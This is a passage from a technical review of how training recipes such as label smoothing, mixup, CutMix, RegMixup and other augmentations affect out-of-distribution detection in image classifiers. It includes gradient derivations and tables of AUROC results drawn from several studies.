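On the two CIFAR datasets, label smoothing and mixing again lower AUROC with MLS, but which one does more harm depends on the dataset. Label smoothing lowers it by 1.0 point on CIFAR-100 and 5.2 on CIFAR-10, while mixing lowers it by 5.2 and 2.7. (Two of the supplement's tables swap the CIFAR-10 rows for label smoothing and mixing. The figures here follow the table that agrees with the rest.) A recipe that harms detection on one dataset can be harmless or useful on another. On CIFAR-10, the complete v2 recipe leaves average AUROC with MLS almost unchanged, because TrivialAugment raises it by more than four points. With KNN, v2 raises the CIFAR-10 average from 91.8% to 95.0%.

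### How label smoothing holds down the top logit

Training changes each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient. Suppose the network classifies a training image correctly, so that its top logit belongs to the true class. With smoothing strength β and C classes, the gradients on that logit are:

```
plain loss:       p_top − 1
smoothed loss:    p_top − (1 − β + β/C)
difference:       β (1 − 1/C)
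```

The gradient of the plain loss with respect to the top logit is always negative, so every step raises that logit, however confident the network already is. With β = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the smoothed gradient is p_top − 0.9001, which becomes positive once the probability passes 0.9001. At a probability of 0.95, the plain gradient is −0.05 and still raises the logit, while the smoothed gradient is about 0.05 and lowers it. The smoothed loss is lowest when the true logit is about 9.1 above the others.

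*The Devil Is in the Margin* (Liu, 2022) describes this as a constraint on the distances between logits. In that analysis, label smoothing approximates a penalty for any difference between the logits, so its gradients keep pushing the model towards a uniform, uninformative prediction. The cross-entropy term pushes the other way, and the two balance at the gap of 9.1.

Xiong and colleagues use the gradient comparison to derive a proposition that, after one step of gradient descent, the top logit rises less with label smoothing or mixup than with the plain loss. In their proof, they write the change in the top logit in terms of the changes in the last layer's weights, its bias and the features. They then keep only the part that comes from the gradient on the top logit, arguing that the gradients on the other logits are much smaller. The remaining part is proportional to the difference in the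 box above.

The proposition covers only a single step from the same starting weights. The two networks differ after that, and training continues for hundreds of thousands of steps. For label smoothing, the balance point largely makes up for this limitation because it shows where training tends to end up. The proof also assumes that the top class is the true one. For a misclassified image, the difference is −β/C, so smoothing pushes the wrong top logit very slightly up.

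The mixup half of the proof is weaker. It replaces the mixup loss by a first-order approximation, and the difference between the gradients on the top logit becomes:

```
Σ_{k ≠ top}  p_k · ( 1 + p_top · log(p_k / p_top) )
```

Xiong and colleagues state that this sum is never negative, and that it is close to zero for confident correct predictions. A simple case contradicts both statements. If the network gives a probability of 0.9 to one of 1,000 classes and divides the rest equally, each of the others gets about 0.0001. The logarithm is about −9.1, the bracket about −7.2 and the sum about −0.72. In this approximation, mixup would push the top logit up about seven times as strongly as label smoothing pushes it down.

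A more direct argument is that the loss on a mixed image is lowest at a finite gap between the logits of its two classes, 0.85 for a blend of 70% and 30%. This limits the logits on mixed images, but how far the limit carries over to clean photographs depends on how the network generalises. The evidence that mixup lowers top logits therefore comes from measurements. Xiong and colleagues compared networks on ImageNet-200 and found clearly lower top logits with label smoothing and mixup, and little change with random erasing or TrivialAugment. Krumpl and colleagues also report that mixup, CutMix and v2 narrow the distribution of top logits in ResNet-50.

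### When lower logits change the ranking

Low logits don't harm detection by themselves, since AUROC depends only on order. Xiong and colleagues' second proposition gives a condition under which they do. Let s_i be the top logit of an ID image and s_o that of an OOD image, and suppose that the new recipe shrinks every ID logit by a share r_i and every OOD logit by a share r_o:

```
old AUROC = Prob( s_i ≥ s_o )
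new AUROC = Prob( (1 − r_i) s_i ≥ (1 − r_o) s_o )
          = Prob( t · s_i ≥ s_o ),   t = (1 − r_i) / (1 − r_o)
```

If ID and OOD logits shrink by the same share, t equals 1 and AUROC doesn't change. If ID logits shrink by more, t is below 1. This lowers ID logits relative to OOD logits, so AUROC falls or stays the same. The argument requires that ID logits aren't negative, which Xiong and colleagues checked on ImageNet-200.

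The six scores used earlier to illustrate AUROC show the effect. Shrinking the ID scores by 30% and the OOD scores by 10% gives:

| | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20, 16, 12 | 15, 10, 8 | 8/9 | 1/3 |
| After | 14, 11.2, 8.4 | 13.5, 9, 7.2 | 6/9 | 2/3 |

The middle ID image now falls below the highest OOD image, and the lowest ID image falls below two OOD images instead of one.

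Real images shrink by different shares. Xiong and colleagues extend the proof to this case, but only when every ID image shrinks by a larger share than every OOD image. Real networks are unlikely to meet such a strict condition. If the ID and OOD shares overlap, AUROC may still fall, but the proposition no longer guarantees it.

The proposition also doesn't establish whether ID logits shrink more than OOD logits, which has to be measured. In a bar chart for ImageNet-200, Xiong and colleagues show a larger relative decrease for ID than for OOD images with both label smoothing and mixup, though they don't print the values. The gradient argument suggests that this happens because label smoothing lowers the logits of training images that the network already classifies confidently. New images of the same classes resemble those training images most, while OOD images share fewer features with them,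 so OOD logits should fall less.

Varying the smoothing strength β tests this account. With 200 classes, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the optimal logit gap from 7.5 to 5.3, yet AUROC on ImageNet-200 rises slightly, from 84.0% at β = 0.1 to 84.5% at 0.25 and 84.7% at 0.5. If small logits were the problem, AUROC should have fallen. It drops only at β = 0.95, to 81.3%, where accuracy also collapses. Xiong and colleagues describe the same numbers as a steady worsening, but most of the damage is already present at β = 0.1. These results fit the view that the difference in logit shrinkage between ID and OOD inputs matters more than the total amount of shrinkage.

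### Why the energy score suffers most

The explanation so far covers only the top logit, but v2 damages energy three times as much as MLS. This may be because energy equals the top logit plus −log MSP, a term that grows as the prediction becomes less certain. With 1,000 classes, that term ranges from 0 when the prediction is completely certain to 6.9 when every class is equally likely.

Some idealised cases show how much this matters when logits are small. In the first three rows, every logit except the top one is zero. In the last, the 1,000 logits scatter randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 2.5:

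| Image | Top logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, plain loss, gap of 20 | 20 | 20.0 |
| Familiar, label smoothing, best gap | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Unfamiliar, all logits zero | 0 | 6.9 |
| Unfamiliar, scattered logits | about 8 | nearly 10 |

With the plain loss, the familiar image scores 20 points higher than the blank unfamiliar one on top logit and 13 points higher on energy. Smoothing shrinks these gaps to 9.1 and 2.3. Moderate scatter in the unfamiliar image's logits is then enough to make it score higher than the familiar image on energy, but not on top logit.

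This calculation shows how energy can fail, but it doesn't fully explain v2. In the ImageNet-200 experiment, label smoothing alone lowered energy's AUROC from 86.7% to 82.2%, slightly below MLS's 84.0%. Something else in the published network, perhaps its long schedule or larger number of classes, must have brought energy down to 53%.

NNGuide is more fragile. On ImageNet-200, label smoothing alone cut its AUROC from 87.8% to 71.5%, and mixup with CutMix cut it to 78.4%. Its formula uses the energy of both the image itself and each of its nearest training images, so an error in energy can compound.

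### Label smoothing and ordinary mistakes

Label smoothing also makes it harder to tell a classifier's correct answers from its mistakes, even though it often improves accuracy. In *Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification and How to Fix It*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found this effect across a range of tasks and architectures when they studied selective classification, in which a system withholds the predictions it is least certain of. A user who needs only the most reliable predictions may therefore be better off with a network trained without smoothing, even if it is less accurate overall.

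The conference version, *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, traces the harm to the gradients on the logits. The better the chance that a prediction is right, the harder smoothing holds down its top logit. The formulas above show this directly. If the top class of an image is the true one with probability q, the extra gradient that smoothing adds to the top logit is, on average:

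```
β (q − 1/C)
```

With β = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the downward push is about 0.099 when q is 0.99, and about half that when q is 0.5. When the top class is certainly wrong, the push turns slightly upward. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence most on the images where the top class is most likely to be correct, which narrows the confidence gap between correct and incorrect predictions.

Xia and colleagues propose logit normalisation as a remedy. After training, it divides the logits by the size of the logit vector. If smoothing has scaled down the logits of reliable predictions, the division removes that difference in scale. Normalisation helps networks trained with label smoothing but not those trained with the plain loss, which don't have this distortion.

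These results concern errors on familiar classes and don't necessarily carry over to OOD detection. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which methods that were good at OOD detection drew the ID scores together, which made mistakes harder to spot. Still, the same uneven push, which training images receive directly and OOD images do not, would shrink ID logits more than OOD logits, so a single cause may well lie behind both harms.

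### Label smoothing and neural collapse

Label smoothing also affects the features. Under the plain loss, the logits of a training image can grow without limit, and those of two images in the same class may have grown by different amounts. Under label smoothing, every image of a class has the same finite target, with the true logit 9.1 above all the others. Because the last layer is linear, the easiest way to give many images the same logits is to give them the same features. Label smoothing does tend to pack the features of each class more tightly, which is one sign of neural collapse.

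Tighter classes could either help or hurt KNN, as with neural collapse in general. In the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, label smoothing lowers KNN's AUROC only slightly, by 0.3 points on ImageNet-200, 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. They didn't measure how far the features had collapsed, so these small drops could be the result of two opposing effects that mostly cancel out.

The stability of KNN suggests that smoothing harms the last layer's output more than the arrangement of the features. Xiong and colleagues propose a fix, AugDelete, that relies on this and retrains only the last layer.

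### A test on the timm recipes

If v2 does badly because it mixes images and smooths labels, other recipes that mix images should do badly too. Several of the timm recipes do so, but the A family combines mixup and CutMix with a different loss, binary cross-entropy. This loss treats classification as a separate yes-or-no question for every class:

```
BCE = −Σ_j [ y_j log σ(v_j) + (1 − y_j) log(1 − σ(v_j)) ],   σ(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−v))
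```

The softmax loss depends only on differences between logits, whereas binary cross-entropy depends on each logit's value. A network trained with binary cross-entropy can therefore give every class a low probability by making all its logits strongly negative. An image that resembles nothing in training could then get a low energy, instead of the 6.9 that 1,000 logits of zero produce.

The results for timm A1 fit this explanation. The table compares the AUROC of three ResNet-50 networks, as measured by Xiong and colleagues:

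| Detector | torchvision v1 | timm A1 | torchvision v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 83.3 | 84.1 | 82.5 |
| MLS | 83.0 | 82.4 | 72.8 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 81.8 | 52.9 |
| ViM | 82.4 | 81.7 | 57.0 |
| NNGuide | 86.7 | 83.0 | 65.8 |

A1 is nearly as accurate as v2, but its detection performance is better than v1's or within a point of it with four of the five detectors. Its advantage over v2 is largest with energy and ViM and smallest with GEN, as one would expect if the loss mainly preserves the overall level of the logits.

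The wider timm collection supports the explanation less well. These are the averages of Krumpl and colleagues over their 21 detectors and eight test sets:

| Recipe | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.07 | 42.05 |
| timm A2 | 86.74 | 55.11 |
| timm A1 | 84.65 | 57.85 |
| timm B2k | 83.49 | 49.40 |
| timm D | 83.47 | 57.26 |
| timm C2 | 83.42 | 47.52 |
| timm C1 | 83.05 | 47.89 |
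| timm B1k | 82.72 | 51.60 |
| timm A3 | 79.07 | 72.55 |
| timm A1h | 75.69 | 69.05 |
| torchvision v2 | 74.33 | 62.90 |

A1 and A2 have the highest AUROC of the ten modern recipes, but A3 and A1h, from the same family, are near the bottom. Binary cross-entropy therefore doesn't guarantee good detection. By FPR95 instead of AUROC, A1 and A2 do worse than all four B and C recipes, and A3 and A1h do worse than v2. A recipe can rank most pairs of familiar and OOD images correctly but still score some OOD images so high that catching 95% of OOD images means flagging many familiar ones.

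The timm results show that a network can train on mixed images and reach high accuracy without the collapse seen in v2. They can't show that the loss makes the difference, because the recipes also vary in schedule and regularisation, and no two networks differ only in the loss.

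## Why does mixup help detection in some experiments and harm it in others?

On ImageNet, both mixup and CutMix lower the average detector's AUROC. On smaller datasets, one 2019 paper found that mixup improved detection, while another found that CutMix improved it and mixup was very harmful. Whether the network also trains on unmixed images explains much of the conflict over mixup, but the early success of CutMix is harder to explain.

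### Experiments on small datasets

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, trained a VGG-16, an older 16-layer network, on STL-10, which has ten classes and only 5,000 labelled training images. They drew the mixing weight from a Beta distribution with α = 0.4, so one image dominated most blends. Their OOD images came from ImageNet classes that the network had never seen, and a second test used Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training images. The score was the top probability, as in MSP, and the figures are AUROC in per cent:

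| Method | Unseen classes | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 80.57 | 73.28 |
| Mixup | 83.28 | 95.93 |
| Dropout at test time | 78.93 | 70.57 |
| Temperature scaling | 56.2 | 54.2 |

The dropout method averages ten predictions, each with random parts of the network switched off. Temperature scaling divides the plain network's logits by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar images.

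The last row shows that low confidence on unfamiliar images doesn't guarantee good detection. The temperature-scaled network was even less confident on the unseen classes than the mixup network, but its confidence on familiar images was nearly as low, so it could hardly be used to separate the two groups. The size of its drop in detection performance is odd, though. With two classes, temperature can't change how images rank by their top probability, and with ten classes one would expect a moderate effect. ODIN even uses a high temperature to improve detection.

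Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, came to the opposite verdict on mixup. They trained PyramidNet-200, a very deep network, on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs and used MSP as the detector. Besides mixup and CutMix they tested Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image and keeps the label. Three of their seven OOD sets contain photographs scaled down to CIFAR's tiny format, two contain small crops of photographs, and two contain pure noise:

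| OOD images | Plain | Mixup | Cutout | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 88.9 | 71.6 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| LSUN, cropped | 86.5 | 76.3 | 85.7 | 90.3 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 84.2 | 56.8 | 82.8 | 91.9 |
| LSUN, resized | 86.4 | 59.0 | 84.0 | 93.7 |
| iSUN | 85.1 | 57.0 | 82.8 | 93.0 |
| Uniform noise | 89.2 | 0.8 | 35.6 | 99.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 90.7 | 23.4 | 24.3 | 99.7 |
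| Average | 87.3 | 49.3 | 68.7 | 94.4 |

The averages depend heavily on the two noise sets. Cutout loses 18.6 points on average, but only 2 on the five sets of photographs. Mixup loses 38 points on average and 22 on the photographs, which is still far more than any of its losses on ImageNet.

An AUROC of 0.8% is much worse than guessing. Almost every noise image got a higher confidence than almost every familiar one, so reversing the score would have given a nearly perfect detector. Such extreme values are possible because a network gives all noise images similar scores. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the plain network accepted virtually all the uniform noise, yet a noise image on average scored below 89% of the familiar images. This can happen only if the noise scores form a narrow band just above the threshold. A noise test then behaves almost like a test with a single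 OOD image, and a shift of that band can move AUROC from near 0% to near 100%, or back.

Mixup loses 10 points on cropped images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, and 27 points on resized ones. Both sets come from the same collection, so the difference must come from how the images were shrunk, which has nothing to do with unfamiliar classes.

### Low confidence on familiar images

*RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also found that mixup harms detection, and noted that this contradicts the result on STL-10. They trained a WideResNet-28-10, a network with fewer but wider layers, on CIFAR-10. Mixup raised accuracy on the test images from 96.1% to 97.0%, and on artificially corrupted versions of them from 76.6% to 81.7%. But it lowered AUROC by 8.5 points on SVHN (house numbers), 5.4 on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 on TinyImageNet.

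They attribute the worse detection to the entropy of the network's predictions, which is zero when the network is certain of one class and highest when it considers all classes equally likely. To see where mixup raises entropy, they took 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes and made 20 evenly spaced blends of each pair, from one image to the other. The network trained without mixup had low entropy nearly everywhere, even halfway between two images. The mixup network had higher entropy at almost every step, including near the ends, where the blend is almost identical to an ordinary photograph. Because the mixup network is also uncertain about familiar images, its uncertainty no longer distinguishes them from unfamiliar ones.

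Pinto and colleagues trace this to the training images. The mixing weight is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so the network never sees an unmixed image and always learns a softened label. That is literally true, but how much it matters depends on α. The Beta distribution gives these figures:

| α | Blends that are at least 99% one image | Average weight of the stronger image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42% | 0.90 |
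| 0.4 | 19% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.75 |
| 10 | practically none | 0.59 |

At α = 0.2, a common choice for mixup, more than two fifths of the blends are practically unmixed, so the argument is much stronger for α = 1. Calibration measurements are consistent with this. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, Thulasidasan and colleagues found an expected calibration error of 2.3% without mixup, 1.9% at α = 0.4 and 10% at α = 1. They attribute the increase at α = 1 to underconfidence.

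Yun and colleagues instead argue that mixup makes the network overconfident about OOD images. AUROC can't distinguish this explanation from low confidence on ID images, because it falls equally whether OOD scores rise or ID scores drop. The entropy measurements support the low-confidence explanation, at least on CIFAR-10. Both effects may well contribute to the near-total reversal on noise in the CIFAR-100 experiment.

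### RegMixup

If the missing clean images cause the harm, putting them back should remove it. RegMixup does this by adding the mixup loss to the ordinary one:

```
L = CE(y_a, p(x_a)) + η CE(y_mix, p(x_mix))
```

Each training step uses a clean image x_a and a blend x_mix. The value of the weight η makes little difference, and Pinto and colleagues set it to 1.

RegMixup trains on clean images as well as mixed ones, and it works best with much stronger mixing than plain mixup. Tuning α for accuracy on held-out data usually gave a value near 0.2 for plain mixup, but 10 or 20 for RegMixup. Plain mixup has to avoid strong blends because they are a poor substitute for real photographs. In RegMixup, the first loss term trains the network on real photographs, so the second can use images about halfway between two classes. The targets for these images are close to 50% for each class, so the network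 learns to be unsure about images that are neither one class nor the other.

In the blending test, RegMixup gave low entropy near both ends and high entropy everywhere in between. The detection results on CIFAR-10 improved accordingly:

| Training | Accuracy | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.14 | 88.61 | 96.00 | 86.44 |
| Mixup | 97.01 | 83.17 | 87.53 | 84.02 |
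| RegMixup | 97.46 | 89.63 | 96.72 | 90.19 |

The last three columns are AUROC. RegMixup recovers all of mixup's loss and gains between 0.7 and 3.8 points over plain training.

On ImageNet, RegMixup removes most or all of the harm mixup does to detection, but it doesn't improve on training without mixup. For ImageNet-200 with MLS, Xiong and colleagues report an AUROC of 86.97% with RegMixup, 87.00% with the plain recipe, and 85.09% with mixup and CutMix together. Among the 56 ResNet-50s that Krumpl and colleagues tested, the RegMixup network averages 88.1% over all detectors and test sets, compared with 89.1% for the baseline and 84.1% for the mixup network.

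Calibration follows the same pattern. The expected calibration error on ImageNet is 3.6% for the baseline, 20.4% for mixup, 18.8% for CutMix and 2.9% for RegMixup. However, RegMixup classifies only 76.7% of the images correctly, half a point more than the baseline, while ordinary mixup reaches 77.6%. Some of mixup's gain in accuracy seems to accompany its harm to detection.

### Mixing for closely related classes

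*Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) studied detection among similar classes, such as bird species or aircraft models. It split each of four datasets (aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds) into 90 to 200 training classes and 12 to 55 held-out classes, which served as fine-grained OOD data. Images from the other three datasets served as coarse OOD data, so a bird classifier had to reject both unknown birds and cars.

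One comparison used MSP as the detector on networks trained with mixtures of ID images. Mixing improved detection of the fine-grained classes but rarely of the coarse ones. The paper presents the method as ordinary mixing, but the loss keeps a separate term for unmixed images, which gives it the same form as RegMixup. The networks also started from ImageNet weights and learned the new classes without mixing, which was added only for a final ten epochs. The result is therefore evidence for training on mixed images in addition to clean ones, but it doesn't show that ordinary mixup helps.

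It makes sense that the benefit is limited to fine-grained classes, because a blend of two sparrows looks something like a third sparrow but not like a car. A network that has learned to be unsure about the blend may also be unsure about the real third sparrow.

Their main method, MixOE, covers the second case by mixing each ID image with an auxiliary outlier, an image from a large web collection that shows none of the training classes. The target moves from the true class towards total uncertainty as the outlier's share grows:

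```
x_mix = λ x_in + (1 − λ) x_out
y_mix = λ y_in + (1 − λ)/C
```

At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, models trained with the pasting version of MixOE rejected 4 to 13 percentage points more of the fine-grained OOD images than models with plain training, and 5 to 28 points more of the coarse ones. Training on the same kind of outliers without mixing them gave similar or larger gains on coarse images, but reduced the share of fine-grained images rejected by 1 to 4 points. Unlike mixup and CutMix, MixOE needs a suitable collection of outliers at training time.

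### What mixing does to ImageNet features

The results so far concern confidence, but mixing also changes the penultimate features. Krumpl and colleagues compared these for four of their ResNet-50s, using the ImageNet test images and five measurements:

- Total variance is the sum of the variances of all the features, and measures how widely the images spread out.
- The participation ratio measures how many directions the spread uses. If s_i is the variance along the i-th main direction, the usual formula is (Σ s_i)² / Σ s_i². It equals 1 when all variation lies along one line, and equals the number of directions when they all vary equally.
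- Sparsity is the share of activations below 0.001, which are in effect switched off.
- The mean norm is the average length of the feature vectors.
- The standard deviation of the norm measures how much that length varies from image to image.

The published values are relative to torchvision v2. Rescaled so that the baseline equals 1, they are:

| Measurement | Baseline | Mixup | CutMix | torchvision v2 |
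|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Participation ratio | 1 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 2.04 |
| Sparsity | 1 | about 1 | about 7 | about 100 |
| Mean norm | 1 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Standard deviation of norm | 1 | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Krumpl and colleagues describe a feature space that compresses steadily from the baseline through mixup and CutMix to v2. Total variance and mean norm fall in that order. The participation ratio, however, drops with mixup and CutMix but doubles with v2, whose features use more directions than the baseline's.

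Much of the fall in variance is also a change of scale. Halving the length of every feature vector would cut total variance to a quarter without changing the images' positions relative to each other. Mixup shortens the vectors to 0.76 of their baseline length, which by itself would reduce the variance to 0.58 of the baseline's, almost exactly the observed 0.57. For CutMix and v2, the variance is about 1.4 and 2 times what the change in length alone would produce, so their features are more spread out relative to their length than the baseline's.

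This helps explain which detectors get worse. KNN scales every vector to length 1 before it measures distances, so shrinking all the vectors equally doesn't affect it. In the ImageNet-200 experiment of Xiong and colleagues, KNN lost only 0.4 points with mixup and 1.3 with CutMix. Logits, however, grow with the length of the feature vector. Equal shrinking would lower all the scores together without changing their order, but the lengths also become less even. Relative to their mean, they vary about 1.5 times as much with mixup as in the baseline, 1.7 times with CutMix and 2.2 times with v2. As a result, more of the familiar images have unusually short vectors and therefore unusually low logits, which makes them easier to mistake for OOD images.

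ReAct depends on a more specific pattern in the penultimate layer. In the baseline, every unit has nearly the same average activation over ID images. Over OOD images, the averages are lower overall but vary sharply from unit to unit. Krumpl and colleagues found that this difference fades progressively with mixup, CutMix and v2.

All five measurements cover only in-distribution images, so they can't show whether OOD features shrink by the same amount, which determines the ranking. They also come from only one network per recipe, and the v2 recipe includes several ingredients besides mixing.

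### Mixup and neural collapse

In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) used smaller datasets to examine in more detail where mixed images fall in feature space. They trained a wide ResNet and a vision transformer with mixup at α = 1 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of small clothing pictures, then projected the last-layer features of the mixed training images onto a plane, three classes at a time.

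With mixup, blends of two images from the same class gathered at that class's point, and the class points were equally spaced, as in ordinary neural collapse. Blends of images from different classes formed narrow channels between the class points, with blends closer to half and half lying nearer the middle of a channel. Without mixup, both kinds of blend lined up only loosely with the class points, and many near half-and-half blends were scattered between the classes. Mixup therefore keeps the collapse of each class and adds an orderly region for images between classes.

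Fisher and colleagues also derived where the features should lie in theory. They treated the features as free variables, which ignores everything the earlier layers can and can't do, and assumed that the weight vectors of the classes, w_i, are already equally spaced. The loss, with a small penalty on the length of the features, is then lowest at:

```
same class i:          f = c · w_i                  for every λ
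classes i and k:       f = a(λ) · w_i + b(λ) · w_k
```

A blend of two dog images should have the same features whatever the mixing weight, while the features of a blend of a dog and a cat move along a path between the two classes' weight vectors as the mixing weight changes.

The theory has a consequence for the choice of score. Solving the equations for ten classes, with the settings that Fisher and colleagues use in one of their plots, gives the following scores:

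| Position of the image | MSP | MLS | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a class point | 1.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Halfway between two classes | 0.5 | 11.5 | 12.2 |

An image halfway along a channel has two high logits. Its top probability is only one half, but its top logit is about four fifths as high as a pure image's, and its energy is higher still. If OOD images fall into the channels, MSP should therefore benefit from mixup more clearly than MLS or energy. The benefit is largest for images that resemble a mixture of two classes, as fine-grained OOD images often do.

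These experiments did not test whether OOD images in general fall into the channels. In the trained networks, the channels bulged outwards compared with the theoretical ones, and when Fisher and colleagues added such a bulge to the theoretical solution, the loss barely increased. Two networks can therefore fit the mixed images almost equally well but arrange the space between the classes differently, so OOD images could land in different places.

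The same picture explains why mixup sometimes improves calibration. Along a channel, the network's confidence falls, and a small disturbance becomes more likely to push an image across the boundary and cause an error, so confidence and accuracy fall together. This explanation applies only to mistakes between known classes, because an image of an unknown class has no correct side of the boundary.

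### Which explanation fits the conflict?

Set side by side, the experiments on mixup and CutMix differ in nearly every respect. The table gives AUROC averaged over the OOD sets named:

| Training set and network | OOD images | Score | Plain | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, VGG-16 | unseen classes | MSP | 80.6 | 83.3 | – |
| STL-10, VGG-16 | noise | MSP | 73.3 | 95.9 | – |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-200 | photographs | MSP | 86.2 | 64.1 | 92.3 |
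| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-200 | noise | MSP | 90.0 | 12.1 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | three image sets | from probabilities | 90.4 | 84.9 | – |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | near and far | MLS | 87.0 | 86.5 | 82.5 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | eight sets | 21 detectors | 89.1 | 84.1 | 79.7 |

**Noise or new classes.** Testing on noise exaggerates the disagreement between experiments but does not cause it. The noise sets produced both the largest gain from mixup and the largest loss, as expected if each set acts almost like a single image. Without them, ordinary mixup improves detection in only one row, by 2.7 points on STL-10. This one gain is weak evidence for a general claim, because changing only the random seed can shift detection results noticeably, as it did for the CIFAR-10 networks of Fang and colleagues.

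**Dataset size.** Mixup harms detection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and both versions of ImageNet, so the number of classes or images can't be the whole explanation. Mixup might still help when the training set is very small, because plain networks memorise such data easily. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that on the CIFAR sets the plain training loss fell to zero within 1,000 epochs, while the mixup loss stayed well above it. STL-10 has a tenth as many labelled images as either CIFAR set, and the fine-grained datasets often have only tens of images per class. But mixup harmed detection most on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, the same number as STL-10.

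The choice of detector changes the size of mixup's effect more than its direction. Mixup lowers AUROC with MSP on CIFAR-100 and with MLS on ImageNet-200, but AUROC with KNN hardly changes on ImageNet-200. The 4.9-point drop on ImageNet-1K is an average over 21 detectors and probably overstates the drop with a well-chosen one.

**The strength of mixing.** Mixing strength matters a great deal within one experiment, but it explains less of the difference between experiments. On ImageNet-200, the harm mixup did to detection grew about tenfold between α = 0.2 and α = 10. Yet mixup helped on STL-10 at α = 0.4 and harmed detection on CIFAR-10, where a milder α of about 0.2 usually gives the best accuracy.

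Mixup can improve detection most where plain training does badly, and the plain STL-10 network had the lowest AUROC of all the plain networks, especially on noise. When Thulasidasan and colleagues added more and more random noise to the input images, this network's confidence fell at first and then rose again, while the mixup network's confidence declined gradually along with its accuracy. Mixup may therefore have fixed a fault that the plain networks in the other experiments did not have to the same degree. The plain PyramidNet, for example, already reached an AUROC of about 90% on noise.

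The best-supported explanation is whether the network also trains on unmixed images, because the experiments on this change only one thing. On CIFAR-10, adding the clean images back turned an average loss of 5.4 points into a gain of 1.8, although the blends became much stronger. On ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, doing the same removed nearly all of the harm. The fine-grained study, whose results seemed to favor ordinary mixup, also used clean images. Blends appear to help as examples of what the network should be unsure about, but to harm detection when the network has no clean images from which to learn the familiar classes.

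This account doesn't explain why CutMix improved detection on CIFAR-100. Yun and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with CutMix on ImageNet. It is probably the same network as the CutMix one in Krumpl and colleagues' collection, since their accuracies are 78.60% and 78.62%. If so, CutMix with the same α of 1 and 300 epochs of training raised AUROC by 7 points on CIFAR-100 and lowered it by 9 on ImageNet. Mixing strength and training time can't explain that reversal. The dataset alone probably can't either, because Xiong and colleagues found a loss of 5.2 points on CIFAR-100 with MLS, though they used mixup and CutMix together.

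The test images are a more likely reason. CutMix gained about 10 points on noise and 7 to 8 on resized photographs, but fewer than 4 on cropped photographs, which had not been rescaled. Using MSP may also have helped, since it lost much less than MLS between torchvision v1 and v2.

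## Do augmentations that leave the label unchanged improve detection?

AugMix improves detection slightly in almost every test, but most other label-preserving augmentations help with some detectors or test sets and hurt with others. Only extreme versions, such as training only on stylised images, do about as much harm as mixup. One likely reason the rest do less harm is that the target stays entirely on one class, so the loss doesn't hold down the top logit as it does with label smoothing.

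### What the augmentations change

Random erasing only blanks out a patch, and PixMix blends in fractals and similar pictures. The other main augmentations work as follows:

- AutoAugment uses the same kind of operations as RandAugment, such as rotation, shearing and changes of contrast, but an automatic search picks the combinations and strengths that give the best accuracy.
- AugMix makes its altered versions with short chains of operations and blends their average with the original. Its usual training loss also penalises differences between the network's predictions for the original and for two augmented versions.
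- Style transfer repaints a photograph in the texture of a painting while keeping the outlines of objects. StyleAugment and Stylised ImageNet both use it.
- DeepAugment passes the image through an image-processing network with randomly distorted weights.

In each case the network has to give the altered image T(x) the same label as the original x. This encourages invariance, meaning features that hardly change when the image does:

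```
G(T(x)) ≈ G(x)
```

Zhang and colleagues suggest that invariance helps detection by making the features depend on the object. An ordinary network also relies on spurious features, such as fine high-frequency patterns, that correlate with a class in the training data but have nothing to do with its meaning. An OOD image that contains such a pattern can then get a high score. If augmentation disrupts the pattern during training, the network has to rely on the object itself, and OOD images should activate it less.

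The same invariance could harm detection. A drawing, a close-up of a fabric or a picture from a faulty sensor differs from ordinary photographs in texture, colour or noise. A network that has learned to ignore those properties may fail to distinguish such images from in-distribution ones.

Together, these arguments suggest that augmentation should help most with near-OOD images, which look like ordinary photographs and differ mainly in the object they show. It should help less, or do harm, with far-OOD images, which often also look unusual.

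### Gains and losses in OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that data augmentations help OOD detection. They tested ResNet-50s on ImageNet-1K, using published weights where these existed and otherwise fine-tuning the torchvision network for 30 epochs. The first row below gives the AUROC without extra augmentation, and the others give the change in points:

| Augmentation | MSP near | MSP far | ReAct near | ReAct far | ASH near | ASH far |
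|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.02 | 85.23 | 77.38 | 93.67 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| AugMix | +1.47 | +1.44 | +2.56 | +0.03 | +3.99 | +0.31 |
| RandAugment | +0.58 | +0.04 | +0.92 | −0.17 | +1.64 | −0.73 |
| PixMix | +0.84 | +0.40 | +1.74 | −2.08 | +0.75 | −3.57 |
| DeepAugment | +0.65 | +1.03 | +1.05 | −1.55 | +0.97 | −1.84 |
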